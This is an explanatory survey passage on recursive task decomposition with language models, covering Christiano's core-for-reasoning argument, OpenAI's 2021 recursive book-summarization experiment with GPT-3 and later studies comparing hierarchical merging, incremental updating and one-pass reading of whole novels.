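# Recursive task decomposition with language models as a test of generic reasoning

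## The claim that a few general moves, repeated, suffice for any task

Task decomposition means replacing a task with smaller tasks whose answers help complete it. It is recursive when the smaller tasks are also split, until somebody can do each piece directly. People have always worked this way in some areas. For example, a company divides a project among departments, and long division turns one hard calculation into a series of easy ones. Some AI safety researchers have made a much stronger claim, that someone could do any intellectual task by repeating a small set of general moves often enough. These moves are splitting a task, answering the parts, and combining the answers.

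Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, made it possible to test this claim. An experimenter can keep each call (one run of a model on one input) very small, split a large task across thousands of calls, and score the combined result.

### The tree of tasks

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) describes a procedure with two operations, then tries it on whole novels. *Decompose* asks for answers to simpler tasks. *Respond* answers the original task, using any answers that have come back. When there are answers to combine, responding amounts to aggregation. Repeating the two operations produces a tree, with the original task at the root, a node for every subtask and leaf tasks at the bottom.

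Paul Christiano, the researcher who did most to develop the strong claim, gives the example question "Was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?" If [a] is the tariff act that the United States passed in June 1930, the root worker, a person or a model, first asks "When did [a] happen?" and gets the answer "June 1930". The root worker then asks when the Depression began and gets "1929". The tariff therefore came too late to start the slump, but it may have deepened it, so the root worker next asks whether the tariff made things worse, which there was no reason to ask at the outset. That subquestion is too hard for a leaf, so the worker who receives it asks how far American exports fell after the act and how large a share of the economy exports had been, and combines the two answers. The root worker then answers that the tariff did not cause the onset of the Depression but may have aggravated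 what followed.

A generic move is a step that makes no reference to any particular subject, such as "split" or "combine". Both operations in Wu and colleagues' pseudocode are generic, since neither mentions a subject such as history. One of them, *decompose*, returns one subtask at a time, so that a later subtask can depend on the answer to an earlier one. Christiano's *Capability Amplification* (2016) uses the same moves to answer a chemistry question. A question-answerer cannot say whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, but it can say how to measure solubility, and that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. Someone who knows only how to ask and compare can then report that sugar is about six times more soluble.

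Wu and colleagues wrote that the procedure can perform any task that is "amenable to decomposition", but they called it "an open question" how many natural tasks meet that condition.

### Christiano's core for reasoning

Christiano's argument for expecting a few general moves to suffice for a great many tasks starts from a measure of query complexity. If every query above some level of complexity splits into strictly simpler ones, the splitting must end in a set of "foundational" queries, too simple to split further. A giant lookup table could hold the human answers to all of them. If the collection is universal, meaning that enough copies working together can become arbitrarily capable, then consulting the table enough times yields arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. Christiano called such a set of queries a core for reasoning.

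In the discussion under Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), William Saunders pointed out that any instructions for people who work on small inputs can be turned into a lookup table by giving a person every possible input and writing down each output. Because the inputs are small, the table is finite and perhaps manageable.

Why should a subquestion be simpler than its parent? Christiano suggested measuring complexity by improbability. Let µ(Q) be the chance that a person who picks questions by a broad mixture of strategies lands on Q, and let the complexity be k(Q) = −log µ(Q). Half the time, the person picks a random question and then one of the N subquestions that arise in answering it. "When did the tariff become law?" arises under the question about the Depression, but also under questions about trade policy, or about the president who signed the act. Its probability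 draws on every one of these parents Qᵢ:

µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N

So the subquestion is simpler than a given parent if that parent holds no more than 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the parents. Someone who saw only the subquestion could not guess its parent with much confidence. With N = 16, the subquestion has to omit about 5 bits of information about its parent. Christiano said outright that this could not be the right definition, and the inequality does not establish that every hard question has such subquestions. It does show that a useful split must leave out most of the context.

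He kept queries small for safety. A long enough input might contain an argument or trick that turns a helpful person, or a model imitating one, against the user, but there are few enough simple queries to search them for such attacks in advance. If even the simplest attack is more complex than the foundational queries, a group that passes around only small pieces never reads an attack.

Two weaker claims are easier to establish. The first is that the tree is computationally universal. If workers can pass references to large objects, a tree of tiny questions can run any program, but somebody still has to come up with the program, and no worker sees more than a fragment of the problem. The second is that some core exists, which is nearly trivial because, if humans are universal at all, all the questions a person could articulate in a lifetime make up a core. Christiano's claim is interesting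 only if a small core is enough. He thought that if the approach worked, there was about a 50% chance that it would use an explicit core that people understand, and a 50% chance that it would use a messy one learned from humans. Experiments with language models bear on the messy kind, since the trained network takes the place of a table whose entries nobody has written down.

### Losing an ability and losing universality

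Christiano did not think that everything splits. Suppose a person has seen a great many English phrases with their French translations and has learned to predict one from the other. She may have no access to what she has learned except by running it: give her a sentence and a translation comes out. She cannot hand parts of that skill to colleagues, because she does not know what the parts are. (The example came from Wei Dai.)

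Christiano proposed to keep splitting anyway and accept the loss. A group would translate a sentence without any member seeing all of it, and the translation would be worse. After enough rounds, the system might contain no knowledge of French and be able only to suggest consulting a dictionary. He described the result as an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common queries. He also granted that the group could never solve some problems, including some that a single human can solve, because it would lack the knowledge or expertise. He thought this was "potentially OK" as long as the group learned a good policy for drawing on outside information, including human expertise, and kept what it learned in a reusable form. He acknowledged that drawing on outside sources brings back some of the risk that small queries were meant to remove.

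*Capability Amplification* gives a simpler example of the same loss. A person's brain encodes a random function on strings of bits, and the only way to compute the function is to feed the person one bit per second and have them report its value. If the procedure can run for only N seconds, no arrangement of copies of the person can evaluate the function on a string longer than N bits. Christiano calls a barrier that no amount of further amplification can cross an obstruction.

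A group that has lost French but remains universal could recover the language by working through dictionaries, grammars and paired sentences, though slowly and with a lot of work. If it loses universality, it stops improving at some level however many members it adds. The harder example in *Capability Amplification* concerns this second danger. The task is to write a very good textbook on general relativity using people who work for one day each and have never encountered calculus. Perhaps nobody can understand the theory in a day from that starting point. The understanding would then have to be spread across many people, none of whom has it alone, and they would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano commented that this "sounds like a hard problem".

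When Wei Dai pressed him, Christiano sketched how decomposition might recover the ability to translate. A worker considers every way of cutting the sentence in two, asks for the plausible meanings of both halves, and then asks which combinations of meanings are plausible together. Each half is treated in the same way. Other workers ask whether a phrase is an idiom, or search a database for similar constructions. Wei Dai offered a sentence with a subtle ambiguity, about some of the undisciplined children in a class who couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time. Christiano's tree found one reading. He conceded that it would have to go a lot deeper to find the other, perhaps with a very large database search, and that working through the whole tree was "exponentially slow". Still, he had played this game before, in which one person names a task that seems hard to split and the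 other splits it, and he had found it very hard to get stuck.

Wei Dai raised a more damaging objection than the loss of French. Splitting a task well requires understanding what the request is for and knowing how such things get done, and people cannot fully put either kind of knowledge into words. If *decompose* depends on skills that work only on whole tasks, a group whose members see only fragments loses the move it needs to rebuild its other abilities. One answer is that choosing a split is also a task, so a worker can first ask what approach to take and then ask for the result of taking it. That helps only if the question about approaches is easier to split than the original task. Christiano said he hoped for a core that starts out poor at such things and grows more competent as the group grows. Wei Dai replied that nobody yet knew whether people acting on small inputs were universal.

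Christiano's later *Towards Formalizing Universality* raises a difficulty for this claim. Under its definition, roughly, a universal system must be better informed than any simpler computation. Limiting a person to small inputs removes know-how, which violates this requirement. The system could instead be judged from an equally limited point of view, but Christiano noted that this risks assuming that point of view is good enough. He wanted a set of inputs small enough for people to behave reasonably on all of them and rich enough to be universal. Whether such a set exists is both an empirical and a philosophical question.

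### From human participants to language models

*Capability Amplification* recommended studying the question with people first, and a non-profit named Ought did so. In a thought experiment, Ought's *Factored Cognition* gives someone 15 minutes and a computer. She can look things up and weigh considerations, but she cannot learn enough physics to explain a broken supersymmetry. She is then allowed to delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of herself, who also have 15 minutes each but run so fast that their answers arrive at once. Every copy then gets 100 copies of its own. The question is which abilities, if any, this process could not reach. Ought used "factored cognition" for any scheme that breaks sophisticated thinking into many small and mostly independent tasks. It built software for recursive question-answering, set up a collaborative experiment with programming puzzles, and by January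 2020 had published a report on people evaluating arguments about film reviews one step at a time.

Running decomposition trees with people is expensive. In Ought's thought experiment, a tree with two full levels below the root takes 10,101 work sessions, or about 2,500 hours of labour, to answer a single question. Wu and colleagues judged that using people for even their book-sized trees would be "prohibitively expensive". A language model is cheap to call, and by default each call has no access to the others, which provides the isolation that Ought had to arrange among its participants. Training was another motive for using models. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, had proposed training models on problems too hard for a person to judge, by combining solutions to easier subproblems into a training signal. Wu and colleagues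 describe that work as limited to simple algorithmic tasks, and natural language was the obvious next thing to try. Ought also moved to language models, and in September 2022 it released a Python library and a tutorial for writing programs out of language-model calls.

The switch weakens the argument. A person who reads five words draws on a lifetime of learning, and a language model draws on what it learned from an enormous body of text. A call at a leaf may therefore apply a large skill to a tiny input, and that skill, like the French translator's, may not itself be broken into pieces. The success of a tree of such calls is little evidence of how small a core could be.

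### How errors add up

Every split adds steps, and each step can go wrong. If a task takes *s* steps that must all be right, and each is right with probability *p* independently of the rest, the whole task is right with probability *p*^*s*. With steps that are 99% reliable, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task succeeds about 4 times in 100,000. To have even odds of getting through a million steps without an error, a system can make only about one error per 1.4 million steps on average.

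Splitting a task is supposed to make each step easier, which should offset the added chances of error. But if a single call gets the whole task right half the time, a chain of 100 steps has to get each step right more than 99.3% of the time to do better.

Real trees can be more or less reliable than the formula predicts. Many tasks can succeed despite a wrong leaf, and a worker higher up may notice that two answers contradict each other and ask again. But a call that combines bad answers starts with worse inputs than any leaf did, and Wu and colleagues saw errors compound at each level of their tree. Asking again also does not fix a mistake that the model makes every time.

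### What a fair test needs

Many experiments show that splitting helps on some task, but a test of the general claim has to use the same moves on different kinds of tasks. A procedure that splits novels and summarizes the pieces may work very well for summarizing and for nothing else. No call should receive the whole problem with all its material, because the success might then be due to that call alone, with the others only recording intermediate work. The experiment also has to compare the results with one-pass processing, in which a single call to the same model gets the whole input and the whole task. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much was lost by splitting.

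It also matters who chose the split, because a good split can contain most of the thinking:

- A fixed rule, such as cutting a text every few pages, comes from the programmer. The model only answers and combines.
- Hand-written examples show the model how somebody divided a few similar problems, so human insight into that kind of problem enters through the examples.
- A trained splitter has learned from many splits or from rewards, and what counts is how it does on kinds of task that were missing from its training.
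- A model that decides for itself, on a general instruction, comes closest to the claim, although it may have met similar problems already divided in the text it learned from.

Even a success that met all these conditions would cover only a finite list of tasks, while the claim is about any task. It would still shift the burden of proof. A failure is harder to interpret. The leaf answers may have been poor, they may have been combined badly, errors may have accumulated, or there may be a better split that nobody tried. Showing that a task cannot be split at all requires an argument like the one about the random function. If one-pass processing merely outperforms the tree, that shows only that decomposition loses some ability, which Christiano conceded in advance. Evidence against universality would have to come from a series of runs with more and more calls, in which the tree's performance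 levels off below what a single reader of the whole can do.

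## OpenAI's 2021 experiment in summarizing novels piece by piece

In 2021 Wu and colleagues, a team at OpenAI that included Christiano, applied recursive decomposition to whole novels using GPT-3, the company's language model at the time. GPT-3's context window, the most text it could take in at one call, was 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 1,500 words. The books in the training set averaged more than 100,000 words, so the model could read at most a percent or two of a novel in one call.

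According to OpenAI's announcement, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), the team wanted to find ways for people to supervise models on tasks whose results take too long to check. The labelers OpenAI paid to write and judge summaries needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarize it, more than 50 times as long as they spent on one piece of the split task. The time needed for 100,000 of these small jobs would have been enough to summarize at most 2,000 whole books. The team did not set out to test whether a few generic moves can carry out any task, but the experiment ran a full-sized tree of calls on a task in ordinary language, so its results bear on that stronger claim as well.

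### From two hundred passages to one summary

The programmers wrote the rule for splitting. If a text is short enough, the model summarizes it. Otherwise, the program cuts it into pieces of similar length and applies the same rule to each piece. It makes the cuts preferably at chapter breaks or other white space, regardless of what happens in the story.

A leaf task covers about 600 tokens of the book, which the model summarizes in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries into one text, which the model summarizes in at most 192 tokens. At higher levels, the program joins up to eight summaries at a time, and the limit rises to 384 tokens. An average book has about 200 leaf tasks and 20 first-level merges, usually with two more levels above them, for a total of roughly 225 model calls.

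*Romeo and Juliet* is a small example, at 25,433 words according to Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*. The model turned the play into 72 summaries totaling 5,809 words, then condensed those into 7 summaries totaling 692 words, and finally into one summary of 116 words.

The general procedure has two operations, decompose and respond, and the model learned only to respond. Every call gives the model some earlier summaries, the text to summarize, and the characters "TL;DR:" to prompt a summary. The text may be a passage from the novel or a series of summaries. Wu and colleagues at first trained one model for leaves and another for first merges, but a single model for all levels worked better.

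A passage from the middle of a novel is hard to follow without context, so each call receives summaries of the preceding text from its own level of the tree, as many as fit in the window. These summaries helped from early on. Supplying the preceding text itself worked less well, because the window was too small for the models to use it.

With 600 tokens reserved for the passage and 128 for the new summary, a leaf call had about 1,320 left, enough for ten earlier summaries at full length. When there were too many to fit, the program dropped the oldest. A call on the 150th passage therefore included summaries of roughly the last ten passages, perhaps a few more if the summaries were short, and nothing from the opening chapters. No call included anything from after its own passage.

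### Training one node at a time

Labelers first wrote summaries for selected nodes, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Labelers then read two of the model's summaries of the same text and picked the better one. The researchers trained a separate reward model to predict these choices, then used reinforcement learning to adjust the summarizer towards summaries that the reward model scored higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained by imitation.

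For leaf tasks, labelers produced comparisons about three times as fast as written summaries. They took about two and a half minutes to read a passage, four to write a summary and one and a half to compare two. The difference was so large because they could make several comparisons after one reading. Comparisons also improved the model more than written summaries did once it was fairly good. On passages from the openings of books, a smaller model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly outperformed one trained on 20,000 written summaries. With half as much data, the two methods performed about equally well.

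Training treated each node as a separate task and did not reward a leaf summary for improving the final one. Labelers judged a summary only against the text the model had received. When the model merged lower summaries, it received only those summaries, so it could get the top rating for faithfully repeating a falsehood in them. Wu and colleagues wrote that they would ideally have asked for a summary of the underlying passage of the book, with the lower summaries as an aid and the original available whenever those summaries were confusing or contradictory. They thought this might have reduced the accumulation of errors. But the original text did not fit in GPT-3's context window, and the arrangement would also have complicated the software and made the labelers' work harder.

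Training started with the leaves at the beginning of each book, then added the first merge above them, and later the whole tree. By the end of the middle stage, the model had trained on 10 to 13 leaves and one merge per book, called the first subtree in the paper. It could already summarize whole books, and readers rated its summaries about as highly as those from models trained on every part of the tree. This is the paper's most encouraging result for the general claim, because the model's skill carried over to later chapters and to merges of merges, neither of which it had trained on. Still, every task in the tree was to produce a shorter version of a text, and the programmers had designed the split so that the tasks would be alike.

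Training also caused a problem that Wu and colleagues call auto-induced distributional shift. During training, the model merges summaries generated by an existing model. Training then changes the model, so when the new version runs on a book, it must merge its own summaries, which differ from the ones it trained on. Another round of training on fresh summaries changes the model again. The mismatch is worst high in the tree and late in the book, where an input has passed through the most calls. Wu and colleagues did not measure it systematically, but they generally found that more training on only the leaves led to better-rated first merges.

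### Ratings from people who had read the books

The main test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. GPT-3's training data predated these books and so did not include them. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and then rated each other's summaries and the models' on a scale from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better.

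The best model, with 175 billion parameters, received a 6 for over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for over 15%. OpenAI says the average human summary scored about 6. With three summaries for each of 40 books, 5% is only about six summaries. The model's average score was well below the human average.

The three summaries of a book differed because a random number shifted where the program cut the text. The program placed these cuts without any information about the plot, but moving them changed the summaries a good deal, even with no other randomness in the model's writing.

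The quality of a summary also depended on how well the model handled each call. The best kind of model, trained with reinforcement learning, produced a summary of Ann Napolitano's *Dear Edward*, a novel about the only survivor of a plane crash, that earned a 6. A model trained only by imitation, under the same splitting rule, produced one that earned a 1 and repeatedly said that Edward is famous because he is the boy from the wreckage. Wu and colleagues had picked the good summary because of its rating, which exaggerates the contrast, but for models of this size reinforcement learning was also significantly better across the whole test. Even the good summary says Edward receives a letter from Mark about money in Mark's will, whereas in the human summary Mark was a passenger on the plane and the money comes from Mark's brother.

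Nobody could compare the tree with summarizing a book in one pass, because GPT-3 couldn't take in a whole book in one call. Wu and colleagues thought that training a model on whole books would probably have been infeasible with simple methods. Without a one-pass comparison, the ratings don't show how much of the gap between the model and the human readers came from splitting the books and how much came from GPT-3's weakness at reading.

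### Scores by word overlap

The team also ran two automatic tests. Both used a score called ROUGE-L, which compares a text with a reference written by a person. Lin, in *ROUGE*, based it on the longest common subsequence: the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference has *m* words, the new text has *n*, and the common series has *L*, then

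recall R = L/m, precision P = L/n, and with equal weights ROUGE-L = 2RP/(R + P).

If the reference is "police killed the gunman", the sentence "police kill the gunman" shares three words with it in order, so recall and precision are both 3/4 and the score is 0.75. "The gunman kill police" shares only two in order and scores 0.5. The score measures shared wording, which is a rough guide to meaning, so "police killed no gunman" would also score 0.75.

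One of the tests was BookSum, a collection of books with reference summaries. On a 100-point scale, the tree's best ROUGE-L score was 17.10. The best earlier system, a model trained on BookSum, scored 13.77. A program that used the reference summary to choose sentences from the book scored 18.31. The tree's score is for the joined summaries from one level below the top, which Wu and colleagues submitted because the final summaries were much shorter than the references. They also could not rule out that GPT-3's original training data included some BookSum material.

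### What was lost on the way up

Readers gave the whole-book summaries significantly lower scores than labelers gave to any of the individual tasks in the tree, partly because the summaries were judged against different texts. A labeler rating a merge compares it only with its input and can't penalize mistakes already in that input, while someone who has read the book penalizes every mistake that survives, whichever level it came from.

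The other automatic test used NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts. Wu and colleagues gave a separate question-answering model the summaries in place of the books and scored its answers by ROUGE-L. The model scored 18.47 with the final summary and 21.03 with the joined summaries from the level just below, so the last merge had discarded material that would have helped answer some of the questions.

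But the final summary was also much shorter, and a summary of that length has to leave out details even if its writer has read the whole book. An average book was split into 200 passages and its final summary had at most 384 tokens, so each passage got fewer than two tokens on average. Measuring how much of the drop came from splitting would require a summary of the same length by a single reader of the whole book, which GPT-3 could not provide.

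Both scores were well below the best earlier result on NarrativeQA, which was 32.0. A far smaller system had achieved it by retrieving passages from the text and using them to answer questions. OpenAI corrected its announcement after learning that earlier work had done better.

### Mistakes from reading a page at a time

Wu and colleagues describe a passage in *Pride and Prejudice* where somebody asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that the request is for a dance, but the leaf call lacked that context and summarized it as a request for "her hand in marriage". A merge is unlikely to correct such a mistake, because the original wording is gone and a proposal is a likely event in a novel.

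This is a case of cross-chunk dependence, where how one piece of a text should be treated depends on another piece. It probably contributed to confusion between characters, which labelers reported as the most frequent and serious fault. Summaries attributed actions to the wrong characters and got their relationships wrong. Sometimes they gave the protagonist the name of a minor character or of the book's author. Wu and colleagues blamed pronouns and long dialogues, and suspected that joining summaries made the confusion worse.

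A summary of Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant* is an extreme example. In the book, the main character, Finn, dies in a crash and watches over the survivors, including her best friend Mo, as a ghost. The model's summary never mentions Finn. Instead, Mo dies in the crash, and two paragraphs later she is at a wedding, where she notices her mother standing alone. Readers gave the summary a 2. In the summary of Yaa Gyasi's *Transcendent Kingdom*, which got a 3, the main character's brother is named Buzz and dies of a heroin overdose. In the next paragraph, someone named Nana dies the same way. The human summary has only one such death, and Nana is the brother. Each sentence might pass as a summary of some page, but the final call failed to combine them into one story.

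Other losses were harder to trace to a particular call. In a mystery, a detail in an early chapter may turn out to matter only at the end, but the leaf call that summarizes that chapter may omit it because later events aren't in its input. A growing love or resentment can be even harder to preserve. A novelist may build it from many small details, each too minor for a chapter summary, so a theme that dominates the book may never reach the merges. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Summaries also tended to overemphasize the early parts of a book and to contain mistakes where the story jumped around in time.

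Even when the facts were right, the summaries often read like lists of events. Wu and colleagues had told labelers to favour summaries that described larger arcs and themes where possible, but the model was poor at judging a character's state of mind or turning a long chain of events into one development. The researchers thought more reinforcement learning on the final merge could in theory help.

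All these faults should do less damage in a book whose chapters make sense on their own, and the results give some support for this. Six of the 40 test books were non-fiction, and the model's summaries of them ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th by average rating, although the model had trained mainly on fiction. The sample is small, and Wu and colleagues called the evidence weak.

Wu and colleagues thought that a learned way of splitting the book might prevent some of these mistakes, but perhaps not all. A call that could query what was happening in the ballroom would have got the dance right, and rereading the early chapters once the ending was known could recover a missed clue. A feeling that grows slowly would be harder to detect, because somebody would have to suspect it before querying every chapter about it.

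### Knowledge from outside the page

The model sometimes filled gaps from memory. One summary used the fact that Anakin Skywalker's daughter is Leia, which the passage did not mention. In another test, the researchers renamed many of the characters in a Harry Potter book, including the villain Voldemort, but the model still turned "you-know-who" into "Voldemort". Relying on memory also led the model to make errors when it summarized *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes*, a prequel to the Hunger Games novels. Its summary mentioned characters from the original trilogy who do not appear in the prequel.

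This makes the success of the tree harder to interpret. A person who had only the page could not have supplied Leia or Voldemort, so the model was using more than the short text given to it in each call. GPT-3's memory of books was very good. On NarrativeQA, with a few examples and no summaries, it matched or beat the best published systems on every measure except ROUGE-L, where it came very close. The main test used new books for this reason. A model can't remember the plot of a new book, though it can still use what it knows about an earlier series or how thrillers usually go.

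### Why training on the whole tree disappointed

After the model had learned the first subtree, the team trained it on the merges higher up, where errors collect. The best model trained on the full tree did about as well on whole books as the one trained on the first subtree, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it.

Wu and colleagues offered several possible reasons. Computing costs had kept them from tuning the largest models much. The input summaries were also worse at higher merges, and labelers agreed less often about which output was better when the input was less coherent, so the training signal there was less reliable.

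The mix of training tasks may also have been wrong. About nine in ten of the model calls needed to summarize a real book are leaves, but only about a third of the tasks in full-tree training were. Consistent with this, the best full-tree model had become worse at the lower levels and better at the higher ones. The mix doesn't explain the last model, whose ratings had fallen at every level. The team had no good hypothesis for that decline and could not rule out a bug in the training code or bad luck in the run. The result is therefore poor evidence of a limit on what merging can do.

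### Telling each call what the summary is for

The team also tried a change that required no further training. For each of 100 questions from NarrativeQA, they ran the tree again with the question added to every call. The model was told to answer the question from the passage or, if it couldn't, to summarize whatever was relevant. The text at the top of the tree correctly answered 29 of the questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries of the same books. For another 8 questions, the answer was partly correct or could be inferred, compared with 12 for the ordinary summaries.

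The sample was small, and the researchers marked the answers themselves. A substantial share of the questions also seemed to be about a different book from the one supplied, so even a perfect reader would have scored well below 100. Still, the number of correct answers nearly tripled with the same model and the same splitting procedure. A leaf call that isn't given the question has to keep whatever usually matters in a story. Wei Dai had argued that splitting a task well requires understanding what the request is for. Here the researchers supplied that purpose in a sentence, and many details that the ordinary tree had discarded reached the top of the tree. But each new question required running the whole tree again, which took about 225 calls for an average book. An ordinary set of summaries can be reused for any number of questions.

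## Piecewise summaries compared with reading the whole book

Wu and colleagues could not tell how much splitting the novels had weakened their summaries and how much was due to GPT-3. Separating the two effects requires a model that can summarize the same book both in pieces and in a single call. Models with context windows of around 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, came out in 2023, and researchers have since tried both approaches on recent books. In the cleanest comparison, from 2024, summarizing the book in one pass beat both methods of splitting it, but replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 helped more. Other results are harder to interpret, partly because a model that can fit a whole book in its context window may still use it poorly.

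### Merging summaries or updating one

Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, compared two ways of summarizing a book that doesn't fit in the model's context window. One, hierarchical merging, uses Wu and colleagues' tree with a model that has no special training for it. The leaf calls are more isolated than in Wu and colleagues' work because each receives only its own chunk of the book, without summaries of the preceding text.

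Incremental updating keeps one running summary. The model summarizes the first chunk, then reads the second chunk together with that summary and writes a new version covering both, repeating this to the end of the book. Whenever the summary grows too long, another call compresses it. The model therefore reads each chunk with some knowledge of the earlier story, but a detail from the opening reaches the final summary only if every later rewrite keeps it. For a book of 190,000 tokens split into chunks of 4,096, that means about 45 updates, compared with only a few merges in a tree.

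Chang and colleagues suspected that the isolated leaf calls might make merged summaries less coherent. They had GPT-4, whose window was then about 8,000 tokens, summarize 100 newly published books by both methods. Four experienced proofreaders read the summaries without the books, marked every passage that confused them, and wrote down what they wanted to know. They marked 840 passages in the updated summaries and only 353 in the merged ones. When they checked one another's work, they agreed with about 80% of the markings. The researchers sorted the errors into eight types, listed here by number per 100 sentences:

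| Type of error | What confused the reader | Updating | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A person, object or place lacks a needed explanation | 7.30 | 3.71 |
| Event omission | Key details of an event are missing | 4.25 | 2.27 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing | 2.75 | 1.21 |
| Discontinuity | The story jumps in time or viewpoint | 2.23 | 1.56 |
| Duplication | The same information appears twice | 2.12 | 1.18 |
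| Salience | A detail has no bearing on the main plot | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Inconsistency | Parts of the story contradict each other | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Language | Wording is ungrammatical or ambiguous | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Omissions were the most common problem under both methods. In one summary, a mysterious man introduces the hero to something called "Arrivalism", and the reader never learns who the man is. Merging produced fewer errors of every type except inconsistency. The difference in inconsistency was 0.06, which is too small to show that working in separate calls causes contradictions, though one would expect it to.

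Chang and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of the instructions. Updating a summary requires selecting material from the new chunk, cutting material from the old summary, and perhaps reorganizing all of it, while merging requires only summarizing or combining. This is mildly encouraging for Christiano's idea, since the simpler steps produced clearer summaries even though each leaf call had less context.

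The number of rewrites also mattered. The researchers scored summaries automatically by the percentage of sentences in which GPT-4 found none of the eight errors. People agreed with GPT-4's markings about as often as with the proofreaders'. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 91.1 with merging and 78.6 with updating. With chunks of 88,000 tokens, an average book needed only three, and Claude 2 scored 90.3 with merging and 90.9 with updating. Weaker models had more trouble with updating. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 84.2 with merging and 67.0 with updating, and the smallest model in the study, LLaMA 2 7B, copied text from the book until it ran out of room.

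Coherence is only part of what makes a summary good, and someone who hasn't read the book can't notice that a character has been left out entirely. When the proofreaders compared pairs of summaries, they found the updated one more detailed 83% of the time and the merged one 11%. They preferred the merged one for structure, 59% to 35%, and narrowly preferred it overall, 54% to 44%. Some of the updated summaries' extra errors may come from having more people and events to explain.

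*BookAsSumQA* (Miyazato, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested what the summaries contained. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to extract relations between characters, events and ideas from 30 classic books and turn the most important ones into questions. The models then wrote 14 summaries of each book, each at most 300 tokens long and focused on one genre, such as romance, crime or history. A separate model call tried to answer five questions per summary, using only that summary. The researchers scored the answers with ROUGE-1, which counts single words shared with the correct answer. With GPT-4o-mini, merging scored 22.49 out of 100 and updating scored 21.90. With Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the scores were 22.43 and 21.91.

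These differences are very small, and no human readers checked the results. The books were also famous enough for the models to know some of the answers already. The questions came from relations found in excerpts of 1,200 characters, so they probably favour facts that a single passage can supply. Miyazato and colleagues did not test one-pass summaries, but they tested retrieval, in which a program searches the book for relevant passages and gives the model only those. Merging scored 25.66 against 22.09 for simple retrieval on books under 20,000 words, but the two were nearly equal on books over 200,000 words, at 20.50 and 20.55.

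### One pass against both kinds of splitting

The most direct comparison uses a narrower task than summarizing a plot. In *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had models profile the main character in each of 126 novels from 2022 and 2023. Each profile had four parts: attributes (such as skills, goals and background), relationships, events and personality. The researchers took reference profiles from a website where literature experts analyse books. Llama-3-70B graded each part from 1 to 5 for factual agreement with the reference. On a sample of 50, its grades correlated with human grades at 0.75.

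Of the 126 novels, 47 had fewer than 120,000 tokens, short enough for GPT-4-Turbo to read in one call. For those novels, it produced profiles by all three methods. The last column gives the results of a separate test, in which a model used the profile to choose which of four options was a character's motive for a decision.

| Method | Attributes | Relationships | Events | Personality | Average | Motives |
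|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 3.98 | 3.83 | 3.72 | 4.28 | 3.95 | 56.8% |
| Merging | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.38 | 4.09 | 3.69 | 51.9% |
| Updating | 3.66 | 3.47 | 3.62 | 3.72 | 3.62 | 61.1% |

Reading in one pass scored highest on every part of the profile. Its lead over merging was largest for events, at 0.34, and smallest for personality, at 0.19. Its lead over updating was smaller for events, at 0.10, than for personality, at 0.56. The small loss on personality under merging is surprising, given how badly Wu and colleagues' model handled states of mind. But personality may be easy to get roughly right, since Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored 3.83 for personality and only 1.98 for events when it used merging on the full set of novels.

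Changing the model raised scores more than changing the method. With merging on all 126 novels, GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 3.06 and GPT-4-Turbo 3.72, a gain of 0.66. Reading the shorter novels in one pass added another 0.26. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet averaged 3.70 when it read those novels whole, about the same as GPT-4-Turbo working from pieces. If book summaries behave like character profiles, much of the gap between Wu and colleagues' model and its human readers was due to GPT-3 itself.

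On motives, however, updating beat one pass. The percentages are consistent with 162 questions, so the lead was probably about seven answers, which could easily be luck. Updating's lead over merging is more believable because it also appeared on the full set of novels, where updating scored 57.8% and merging 53.7%. When the researchers removed one part of the profile at a time, only removing events lowered the score much, and updating preserved events better than merging did. But this can't explain why one pass came second, because one pass gave the best account of events of the three.

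Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, got the opposite result for plot summaries. They summarized 194 recent books and scored each summary by breaking it into single facts and matching them against an expert's summary. Llama 3.1 70B scored 42.2 with merging and 35.2 in one pass, and the 8B version scored 37.8 and 33.2. But the models' context window held 128,000 tokens and the average book had 133,000, so the one-pass summaries were made without part of many books. If the missing part was the ending, that would hurt a plot summary badly. The cut was small for a book of average length, however, and Llama may also have been poor at using such a long input. The published scores pool the books that fit with those that didn't, so we can't tell from them whether the missing text or the long input mattered more.

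### What a whole-book reader keeps and what it drops

Some claims about a novel are hard to check without reading most of it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduces NoCha, a test built around such claims. Readers of recent novels wrote 1,001 pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false. The model receives the whole book and one claim at a time, and gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing would score 25%.

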